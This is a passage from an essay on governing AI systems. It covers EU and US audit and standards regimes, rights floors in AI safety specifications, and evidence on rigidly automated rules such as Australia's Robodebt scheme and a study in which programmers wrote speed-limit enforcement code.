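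Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that this arrangement would leave much of the real rule-making to standards bodies, which have little experience of fundamental rights and in which consumer groups and other civil society organizations have little influence. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that companies and consultancies supplied just over half of the 143 members of the European committee on AI standards. EU law requires standards bodies to encourage consumer groups and trade unions to take part but does not give them a vote.

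Defenders can answer that engineers know how to test a system, that the Commission may reject a standard or write its own specification if the standards fall short, and that the act does not leave matters such as its outright bans to standards. This defense is weaker when a standard sets an acceptable failure rate, because the Commission checks the standard late, when rejecting it would mean losing years of work.

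Two rulings brought standards closer to ordinary law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder sued its supplier over crushed stone that had swelled and cracked the floors of a youth center in Dublin. The case depended partly on a harmonized standard for stone, and the Court of Justice held that such a standard forms part of EU law, so the Court can interpret it. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two nonprofits had asked the Commission for standards on toy safety, and it had refused in order to protect copyright. The Court ruled that the public interest in knowing the law outweighed that protection. People can therefore demand to read a standard and ask a court what it means. It is less clear whether a court would review the value choices in it.

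CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for the AI standards. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures intended to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Small groups of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip the usual final vote if the national bodies had already approved a draft. The EU later postponed the main duties on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. As of December 2026, no company yet needs the presumption to meet those duties. The delay gives the public more time to comment on the standards, but the exceptional measures can remove one of the few formal votes on them.

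### Private verifiers in California and Illinois

A safe harbor protects a company that meets a standard from some legal claims. It can encourage careful design, but it may also take away rights from people who never agreed to the standard. If certification gave the grid company full protection, a family injured by a blackout would lose its claim because of an arrangement between the company and its verifier.

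California considered a safe harbor of this kind. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have let private bodies certify AI systems and might have protected developers of certified models in civil suits. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, as the source of the bill. A later version, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analyzed, would instead have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards.

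The governor signed a much weaker law on September 9, 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no commission and no safe harbor. By 2028 a state agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and developers don't have to hire a designated organization. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a passed audit under one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

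This follows an old principle of American negligence law. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radio to receive the weather forecast. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt precautions. Under SB 813, a jury could similarly decide that a grid controller was unsafe even though it met its verifier's standard.

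The law sets looser rules for who helps write the criteria. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but it consults consumer, labor and civil society groups, among others, only "as appropriate". A verifier may also take payment at market rates from the company it assesses. The payment cannot depend on the result, but a strict verifier could still lose customers to a lenient one.

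A companion law signed the same day, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), deals with some of these conflicts. California must open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may sell an audit of compliance with state AI law without registering. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and the public can report misconduct. The agency can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the state attorney general. These rules make auditors more honest about whether a system meets a standard, but they do not determine what the standard should be.

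Illinois went further in July 2026 by making audits compulsory. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires large developers to write and publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the third state law of this type, after California's and New York's, and the first to require an independent audit. The act takes effect in January 2027, and the annual audits begin a year later. The audit requirement covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

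Illinois officials also receive information that an auditor's certificate would not give them. The state's emergency management agency gets regular summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

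But the developer still writes the framework. An auditor can establish that a company kept the promises in it, and the public can compare companies' promises, but neither can make a company promise more. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company at the threshold. The act also reserves the regulation of AI to the state, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, so a town could not adopt a stricter rule. There is a case for uniform rules when the same model serves every town, but it would be stronger if the state had set the level of acceptable risk itself.

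### The White House accord

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, quotes McNerney, who wrote SB 813, as saying that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks. Within three weeks, on September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which is not law. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

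The accord lists four layers of control: companies monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and chemical threats, an internal team checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor is brought in, and a board committee oversees the results. The auditor must assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), but that text does not specify how much risk the companies should allow. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and leaves the companies to develop standards at regular meetings.

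Trump called the voluntary AI safety accord he signed with six tech companies "morally binding". Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord carries no legal weight. It also sets no penalty for breaches. The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall objected that it lets companies "define what counts as safety" (MercoPress, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, 2026). Trump's signature did not give the accord democratic authorization, because he did not use any power to make rules. Nobody outside the companies had a vote on the text, and an injured person could not sue to enforce it.

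Courts could still become involved indirectly. The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that deceives customers about its safety practices. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that meetings between competitors to set standards may raise antitrust concerns. This is an obstacle to private bargaining over safety, since companies that agree to be more careful can also be agreeing to compete less. Public supervision would reduce the problem, because officials could check whether a proposed standard protected the public or only the companies already in the market.

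The accord has had some practical effect. On December 3 the White House announced that the companies would each hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Voluntary steps can start sooner than a statute, and they let auditors gain experience before a legislature makes audits compulsory. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Congress was already considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with similar requirements. Democrats won both houses in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues found it unclear what form federal AI legislation would take and thought the states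 might move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

### What an agency must keep for itself

Recent litigation over horse racing tested how much rule-making power an agency can hand to a private body. In 2020 Congress had a private authority draft national rules on doping and track safety. The FTC had to approve any draft that was consistent with the statute, even if it thought another rule would be better. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that this gave the private authority too much power. Within weeks, Congress amended the law so that the FTC could change the rules itself, though the private authority still does most of the drafting. Appeals courts then upheld the rule-making part of the law.

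An agency that receives a bargained specification needs the same power to make the final decision. It should approve the specification explicitly. Letting figures take effect when officials stay silent may be tolerable for a quarterly phone charge, but a cap on deaths should be signed by someone who can lose their job over it. The agency also needs the preference data, the world model and enough staff to rerun the formula with different inputs. Without these, it could only pass on the figures it was given, like the executive in *Meroni*.

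The agency has to keep its power to depart from the specification after the controller is switched on. If only the company can alter the software, or if a new specification would take two years to verify, the agency's legal right to change the limit is of little use in an emergency. A license could require the operator to keep a tested fallback, such as human control at reduced capacity, so that officials can suspend the specification while they correct it.

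The company may concede less if it knows the deal could change later, and the ethanol dispute shows why the other parties might also distrust officials who can rewrite a deal. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons helps with both problems. When it departs from an agreement, it should have to say which part it is changing and what evidence or statutory duty justifies the change, and the signatories should be able to challenge that explanation in court. The agency should also have to explain itself when it follows the agreement. A village that had no seat at the negotiations is entitled to hear why six deaths a year are acceptable, and it should have the same right as the signatories to challenge the answer.

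## Human rights that aggregation may not trade away

An agency could follow every legal procedure, publish its reasons and still approve a grid specification that always cuts off the same village first, because everyone else prefers it. A rights floor could rule that out by protecting something that the aggregation rule may not trade away, however many people would gain.

### Trumps and side constraints

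In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps that individuals hold against collective goals. If a person has a right to something, a benefit to the community is not enough reason to take it away. Dworkin was especially concerned about external preferences, his term for preferences about what other people should have. Suppose some residents want the villagers to have less electricity because they dislike the villagers' religion. If the aggregation rule counts that wish, the villagers lose electricity because others think less of them, even though every preference has equal weight. Ballots and surveys seldom reveal which preferences are external, so Dworkin used rights to remove from collective choice the decisions that such preferences would probably distort.

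Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), treated rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of minimizing rights violations. In one of his examples, an official could calm a murderous mob by punishing a man he knows is innocent. Minimizing violations would require punishing him, since the mob would violate many more people's rights, but a side constraint forbids it. A safety specification has to make the same distinction, because a grid controller built to minimize violations might deliberately black out one village to stop saboteurs from blacking out two.

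Dworkin accepted that a government might override a right to prevent a catastrophe, and Nozick left open whether his constraints would apply in such a case.

### Sen's paradox

Even a very small floor of rights can block an outcome that everyone prefers. Amartya Sen proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), using two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that British prosecutors had tried to ban as obscene. Prude dislikes the book but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy making Prude read it even more.

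| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Sen kept two of Arrow's conditions, that a rule must work for any set of individual rankings and respect unanimous preferences. He added a third, that at least two people must each have one pair of options that their own preference decides.

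Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, and that choice is his own business, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude". Lewd would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, and that choice is his, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". But both men prefer that Prude read it rather than Lewd, so "Prude" ranks above "Lewd". The ranking is circular, so whichever option the group picks, another ranks above it.

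The example covers any case in which the two protected pairs share one option. If the pairs share no option, let one person decide between p and q and the other between r and s. Suppose the first person ranks the options s, p, q, r and the second ranks them q, r, s, p. Liberty puts p above q and r above s, while unanimity puts q above r and s above p, which again forms a cycle. If both people decide the same pair, the rule contradicts itself whenever they disagree. So no rule can meet all three conditions and avoid cycles.

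Nozick replied that rights shouldn't contribute to a collective ranking. They remove options first, and the group chooses among the rest. Prude then declines the book and Lewd reads it, which is consistent, but both would have preferred that only Prude read it. They could sign a contract to that effect, but enforcing it would require someone to check what they read at home. Dworkin could answer that both rankings depend on external preferences and that the rule should ignore them. This also avoids the circle, but it disregards something the two men agree on. Anyone who writes a floor into a specification should therefore say whether the people it protects may waive it. If they can't, it may block a change that all of them want.

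### Whom a driverless car should spare

The Moral Machine, a website described in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018), was the largest attempt to collect public preferences about machines and killing. In each of 13 scenarios, visitors chose whether a driverless car should stay on course and kill some characters or swerve and kill others. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of victims and their age, sex, fitness and social status. The site collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

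The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than an old character's. Respondents also favored high-status people, such as executives, over homeless people, and spared criminals less often than dogs.

The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster many Asian and Islamic countries, and the Southern cluster mainly Latin America and countries with French influence. The preferences for the young and for people of high status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Respondents also favored high status more strongly in countries with greater economic inequality, so an aggregation rule that used their answers could build existing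 inequality into the car's software.

Volunteers produced the Moral Machine data, and those who reported their demographics were mostly men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. The volunteers also had to choose a victim. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) added the option of treating people equally, most of their participants chose it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to turn the answers into rules. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues had already tried to do so in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), which modeled the preferences of about 1.3 million users of the site and combined the models into a voting rule for such dilemmas. They presented the system as a proof of concept.

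Germany had already rejected much of this. Its transport minister had asked 14 people, including lawyers, philosophers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. Rule 9 of their report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), strictly prohibits distinguishing between potential victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although under the rule general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

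The commission relied on the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, which struck down a 2005 law that had allowed the defense minister to order the air force to shoot down a plane if nothing else could stop someone from using it to kill. If a hijacked plane with 100 passengers is heading for a stadium that holds 10,000 people, adding up lives favors shooting, and so would a vote among everyone at risk. But the court held that the state would be treating innocent passengers as mere objects by killing them to save others.

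The judges rejected the argument by the law's defenders that the passengers were doomed anyway. They held that a life has the same protection however little of it remains, and that officials on the ground could rarely be sure what was happening on board. They also called the idea that passengers consent by boarding "an entirely preposterous fiction", which is a warning to anyone who would base a specification on hypothetical agreement. The state has a duty to protect the people in the stadium, but it may use only constitutional means.

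A car's software differs from an order to shoot because programmers write it before anyone knows who the victims will be. Suppose a car must hit either three people in its path or one person beside it, and each of the four is equally likely to be in any position. Each has a 75% chance of being hit if the car goes straight and a 25% chance if it swerves. Until they know where they will be standing, all four have reason to want the car to swerve. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving accepted this reasoning on the condition that the programming reduces the risk to every road user equally. If the person beside the car is nearly always a cyclist, the programming doesn't meet this condition, because cyclists would bear the risk that everyone else escapes.

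The same argument could support favoring the young, since everyone is young first and might want better protection then. But people who are already old when the cars arrive would get less protection without ever having had the benefit, and the argument doesn't support preferences based on sex or status. The commission banned distinctions by age along with the others. It could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and it can save only some of them, and it recommended further study.

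### Writing a floor into a specification

Suppose an aggregation rule gives a policy π the score W(π), and the policy commits V(π) rights violations. A developer can write a rights floor as a constraint by discarding every policy with V(π) above zero and then picking the one with the highest W(π) among the rest. Alternatively, the developer can use a penalty and pick the policy with the highest W(π) − λV(π), where λ is the number of points deducted per violation. If λ is 1,000, a violation that adds 1,001 points to W(π) still raises the policy's final score. Any finite λ has this weakness, because the combined gains of a large enough crowd can always exceed it.

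Kazeev and Phan treat accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as minimum constraints, and let an AI refuse a request when no answer satisfies all of them. Refusal works for a chatbot, but a self-driving car with a child in front of it can't decline to act, because continuing to drive is also an action. Commercial pressure can also weaken a minimum that its supporters call non-negotiable. Kazeev and Phan concede that users would abandon an assistant that was too strict about honesty, so they would settle for a standard higher than that of the surrounding society.

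Physical harm is harder to exclude than dishonesty. Brakes fail and people run into the road, so a realistic world model assigns some probability of a violation to every policy that lets a self-driving car move. If the specification requires that probability to be zero, the only permitted policy is to keep the car parked. If the machine is an ambulance or a grid controller, people may also die because it stays switched off, in which case no policy meets the requirement.

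The usual solution is to cap the probability of a violation at some small number δ. If δ is 1 in 10 million per trip, a country where driverless cars make 50 million trips a day could still expect up to five violations a day. A cap ten times stricter would reduce this to one every two days, but the cars might have to drive more slowly. Choosing between the two caps means trading violations against travel time, which is the kind of trade-off the floor was meant to prevent.

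Defenders can reply that the trade-off happens once, in public, and that no later vote on routes or speeds can loosen the bound. They can add that ordinary drivers also impose small risks, and that hardly anyone thinks each drive to work violates the rights of every pedestrian on the way. But Nozick asked how small a risk must be before imposing it no longer violates a right, and doubted that a theory of natural rights could give a principled answer.

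An average can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose one trip in 100 passes close to a wheelchair user and all the violations happen on those trips. If the average risk is 1 in 10 million per trip, the risk on those trips is 1 in 100,000. Rights belong to individuals, so a bound should apply to each person, or at least to each group that faces a different risk.

Some protections can still be absolute, because they concern what the software does rather than what happens on the road. To check rule 9, a verifier could test whether the car would choose the same victim if only the age or sex of the people in the scene changed, and a brake failure would not affect the result. But age is related to other things the car must detect, such as how fast someone walks. The car should be allowed to use walking speed to avoid hitting an old man, but not to select him as the victim. A specification that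 failed to separate these uses could disadvantage old people through a score that looks neutral, much as disabled people objected that QALYs disadvantaged them.

### Who draws the floor

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that people disagree about rights as sincerely as they disagree about anything else. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999) and *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), he argues that a society that takes rights seriously should normally settle these disagreements in an elected legislature. Judges who disagree about a right also vote, so a court still decides the question by majority rule, but with far fewer voters. In the hijacking case, eight judges struck down a law that the German parliament had passed. No ordinary political majority could reverse their reasoning about dignity, because the German constitution forbids amending that principle.

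Floors for AI systems are especially open to Waldron's objection when nobody elected the people who wrote them. Fourteen appointees, two of them from carmakers, wrote the German driving rules. The choice of floor also matters a great deal, since barring a single option made four different aggregation rules agree in the driverless taxi example.

One reply to Waldron is that a majority should not judge the limits of its own power. He answers that whoever has the final word, including a court, judges their own power. Dworkin gave a better reply in *Freedom's Law* (1996), arguing that a majority has authority only over people whom the community treats as equal members. Protecting that status is then part of democracy rather than a restriction on it. Waldron himself assumes a society broadly committed to everyone's rights and allows that his argument may not hold where a majority is prejudiced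 against a minority. Even on his view, a village that its neighbors have always outvoted could therefore have a good claim to a court's protection.

Legislatures can also set floors. In 2021 the German parliament wrote into its road traffic law that a driverless car may not weigh human lives by personal characteristics. Members of the European Parliament voted by 405 to 133 for a resolution that proposed adding "algorithmic transparency" to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The resolution cannot amend the Charter by itself, but it shows that representatives can debate which rights belong in the floor. Numerical bounds need such a debate most, because judges can explain why nobody should die for being old but have no legal argument for accepting a risk of 1 in 10 million and rejecting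 one of 1 in 5 million.

Robert Alexy, another legal philosopher, raises a different difficulty by arguing in *A Theory of Constitutional Rights* (1985) that most rights are principles, which the state must fulfill as far as possible and courts balance against other principles by a test of proportionality. An interference with a right must serve a legitimate aim, be the gentlest measure that works equally well, and bring enough benefit to justify the harm to the right. To compare benefit and harm, he later proposed scoring each as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). Suppose a taxi company wants to store the face of every pedestrian its cars pass. If the intrusion is serious and the gain in safety moderate, the ratio is 4 to 2 and privacy outweighs safety. If the cars deleted each face after a second, the intrusion might be light, in which case the ratio would be 1 to 2 and the company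 could go ahead.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court balanced in this way in the hijacking case. It found that shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board could be proportionate, because they had created the danger and could end it at any time. The law was void even for that situation, but only because the federal parliament had no power to pass it. If courts weigh even the right to life, a specification that treated every right as absolute would be stricter than constitutional law.

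Jürgen Habermas objected that balancing turns rights into one more interest to weigh, and Alexy's scale looks like a small aggregation rule whose inputs somebody must choose. But it differs from a vote because the intrusion is no less serious when more people want the faces stored, and because a judge has to give reasons for the grade. Rights that courts balance can therefore still restrain a majority.

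A reasonable design would keep the absolute part of the floor short, perhaps little more than the ban on choosing victims by personal features. For other rights, the legislature would set the limits after a published proportionality assessment, and people harmed by those limits could ask a court to review the grades.

### Floors in European law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is the closest existing law to an absolute floor for AI. As adopted in 2024, it banned eight practices, including social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment and predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from their profile. No developer can escape these bans by showing that the public approves. But the legislature built trade-offs into some of them. Police generally may not use live facial recognition in public places, yet national law can allow them to use it to search for a missing person, prevent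 an imminent threat to life or find a suspect in a serious crime. None of the eight bans limits how many deaths a safety specification may accept.

Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private companies, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. They must identify who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, and what they will do if it occurs, but the article sets no level of harm at which they must stop. It exempts critical infrastructure, including systems that manage road traffic or the electricity supply, and does not cover cars, which come under separate safety legislation. The grid controller and the driverless taxi would therefore not need this assessment.

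The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, has written a treaty with a wider scope. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, open for signature since September 2024, requires states to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories after Albania signed in June. But in late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only one ratification, by the EU on May 15, and no date of entry into force. The Council of Europe requires five ratifications, at least three of them from its member states, and then a wait of at least three months before the treaty takes effect. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states.

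Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. Signatories are still legally bound not to defeat the treaty's purpose while they decide whether to ratify.

How far the treaty binds companies will vary by country. Governments can apply its provisions to private actors directly or take other measures, according to The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*. Norway has declared that it will apply them directly, while Ukraine has chosen other measures and the EU will rely mainly on the AI Act. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the convention to be less effective because it exempts most private-sector activity. A conference of the states that join would monitor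 how they carry it out, but it would not be a court. A villager who believed that a grid specification violated her rights would still have to sue under national law, EU law or the older European Convention on Human Rights.

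## Evidence on rules enforced without discretion

A lawsuit can take years, and meanwhile a verified controller would keep applying the specification that the villager was challenging in every case, including cases its writers didn't foresee. Philosophers have long discussed what people lose when a rule allows no judgment, and experience with automated rules shows how they lose it.

### Cases the authors did not foresee

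Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws have to be general and that any general statement will be wrong in some case. The *Rhetoric* gives the example of a law against wounding with iron. A man who hits somebody while wearing an iron ring breaks the law as written, though the lawmakers were not thinking of rings. Aristotle's remedy was equity, which means correcting a law to say what the lawmakers would have said if they had known of the case. He attributed the error to covering varied circumstances with general words and did not blame the lawmakers.

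The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called a related problem the "open texture" of law. In 1958 he discussed a rule banning vehicles from a park, which clearly excludes cars but may or may not exclude roller skates. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he explained that lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are partly unsettled too. Someone who bans vehicles wants quiet, but until a child arrives with a noisy electric toy car, he hasn't decided how much quiet to give up for children's play. Lon Fuller objected that even clear cases depend on a rule's purpose, and asked about a military truck that veterans want to display in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (2020) explains that the rule doesn't cover it when read according to its purpose, because the truck poses no comparable risk.

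The grid could face a similar case if its specification requires the controller to cut off schools before hospitals in a shortage. Suppose a flood closes a hospital, and doctors move patients on ventilators into a school gym. A human operator who heard about this would keep the gym supplied. The controller would still class the building as a school and cut it off, and its proof certificate would remain valid.

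A fair vote on the specification would not have prevented this. The residents ranked schools against hospitals, but the ballot did not include a school being used as a hospital. Nearly all of them would probably want the gym to have power, so following the ranking they voted for would go against their wishes. With better deliberation, they might have anticipated floods, but they would have missed some other case. Hart's second point is an even harder problem for an aggregation rule, because people may not yet have a preference about a choice they have never considered.

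Defenders of the vote can answer that statutes also bind people in cases the legislature did not foresee. But judges and officials normally interpret statutes, and people who accept a general rule on that understanding have not clearly accepted the same rule applied by a machine that cannot interpret it.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Even a numerical rule needs interpretation. Lisa Shay of the US Military Academy and three colleagues showed this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and gave 52 programmers the data and the speed limits along the route. Each programmer worked alone to write a program that would detect violations and issue mock tickets. The programmers were third-year computer science students and had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"*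 (2013).

Shay and her colleagues gave three groups different instructions. One group had to enforce the letter of the law. Another had to enforce its intent, which could mean tolerating minor violations. The third worked from a detailed written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had reviewed.

Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that, for the same journey, students' programs for issuing speeding tickets issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. If a sensor took one reading a second, a car that spent ten minutes above the limit could get anywhere from no tickets to 600. Programs written to enforce the letter of the law were especially likely to issue far more tickets than a police officer would.

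The programmers could not tell from the speed limit whether two minutes of continuous speeding was one offense or 120, or what to do about hills, which pushed the car over the limit even with cruise control set exactly to it. Police officers usually deal with such problems by ignoring the first 5 to 10 miles per hour over the limit. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the programmers said no when Shay's team asked whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs. One would have agreed if she could write in a secret exception for herself.

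Students with one car's data and no real drivers to punish may have been less careful than a government agency would be. Shay and her colleagues thought a detailed specification and rigorous testing could reduce the variation. They also warned governments against leaving such choices to contractors, and that warning applies equally to an aggregated specification.

Adding a lawyer to the team may not be enough to prevent errors when law is turned into software. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn part of US bankruptcy law into software that would advise the public. Six teams paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Even these teams mostly produced tools that gave wrong advice and made the law look stricter than it is, and the participants did not notice the errors. The teams were small and worked under time pressure, but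 Escher and colleagues point out that many real legal tools are built under similar conditions.

*When logic lays down the law* (2018) examines European rules on tachographs, the devices that record how long truck drivers drive and rest. Computers enforce these rules, but the rules are often unclear, so programmers end up deciding what is legal. The paper argues that such laws should be as precise as mathematics, and considers making the software the official law. Legislators would then make the decisions that now fall to programmers, which is an improvement for rules about counting hours. It would not have helped the patients in the gym, because a precise definition of "school" can be just as wrong about them as a vague one.

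### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government began using an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. Benefits depended on what a person had earned in each two-week period, but the scheme often took their annual income from tax records and assumed they had earned it evenly across the year.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 of earnings in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, she gets a bill for A$6,500 although she owes nothing. An expert who analyzed averaging for the official inquiry wrote in The Conversation that it was especially unreliable for people without standard full-time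 hours and for students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people over about four and a half years, according to Broker Daily. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. The Federal Court ruled against the scheme in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

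A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). Averaging, as the scheme used it, did not even produce accurate results (Robodebt Royal Commission, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The conflict with social security law was known from the start (Schneider, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). The inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions about whether the scheme was legal.

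In Robodebt, officials replaced Parliament's rule, which was based on income in each fortnight, with one that averaged annual income, so the case is not an example of a computer enforcing a valid law too strictly. Formal verification against a specification to "average the annual income" would not have caught this, because the software did that correctly. The case is not simple evidence for human judgment either, since people with plenty of discretion designed and defended the scheme. Recipients lost the caseworker who might have asked an employer for payslips before demanding money. They had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with records several years old.

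### When nobody can break the rule

Recipients could at least contest a debt after the scheme had raised it. Perfect enforcement, which either prevents people from breaking a rule or always catches them, can remove disobedience as another way to contest rules.

Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, distinguishes ordinary law, which tells people they "shouldn't" do something, from technology that ensures they "can't". He lists several drawbacks of the technology, including the loss of rare crimes that benefit society and of public debate about the underlying rule. Jonathan Zittrain had raised a similar worry in *The Future of the Internet* (2008). He argued that when enforcement takes effort, police, prosecutors and juries can decline to apply a law that the public no longer supports, which shows legislators that something is wrong. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword adds a moral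 concern in *Law, Technology and Society* (2019), that people who cannot do wrong no longer choose to do right and get less practice in telling the two apart.

In 1961 Estelle Griswold opened a birth control clinic in Connecticut, where contraception was illegal, partly to be arrested. Her conviction reached the Supreme Court, which struck down the law in 1965. If a machine had controlled the supply of contraceptives and released none, there would have been no conviction to appeal. Opponents of the law could still have campaigned against it, but they had already failed in the legislature for decades.

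How much this matters depends on what civil disobedience is for. John Rawls described it as a public, nonviolent breach of law that appeals to the majority's sense of justice. He allowed protesters to break a different law from the one they oppose, so residents who object to a grid specification could still block a road. That would draw attention, but it would not show the public what the specification does the way Griswold's arrest showed what her state's law did. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), Candice Delmas defends some secret lawbreaking, such as hiding people who had escaped from slavery. This protects people even if it persuades nobody, and blocking a road would not provide that protection.

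Joseph Raz argued that citizens of a liberal state have no general right to civil disobedience because they already have a right to take part in politics, though he accepted that breaking the law may sometimes be justified. On his view, residents lose less when they have voted on the specification and can vote again.

People can also change a rule they are unable to break. In the 1970s the US government briefly required that new cars not start unless the driver wore a seatbelt. Rich describes the public outcry, which led Congress to forbid the requirement. But the device annoyed drivers every day, and most voters were drivers. If a controller always cuts off the same village, few people outside it will have a reason to complain.

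### Replies in favor of perfect enforcement

Discretion benefits some people more than others. Police officers in Boston often wrote down a lower speed than they had observed, which reduced the driver's fine. *Detecting Racial Bias in Speed Discounting* (2010) found that minority officers were harsher than white officers to all motorists, and especially to minority motorists. A driver's fine therefore depended partly on which officer stopped her. A machine that applied the same speed reduction to everyone would remove that difference.

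Automated enforcement can leave a margin for small violations. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, used the records of more than a million cars to study speed cameras that issued tickets only above a set cutoff. After a ticket, drivers' rate of speeding fell by a third and repeat offenses fell by 70%. This is good evidence that automatic punishment can improve behavior without punishing every small violation. The study is weaker evidence for designs that make violations impossible, because these drivers could still speed and chose to slow down.

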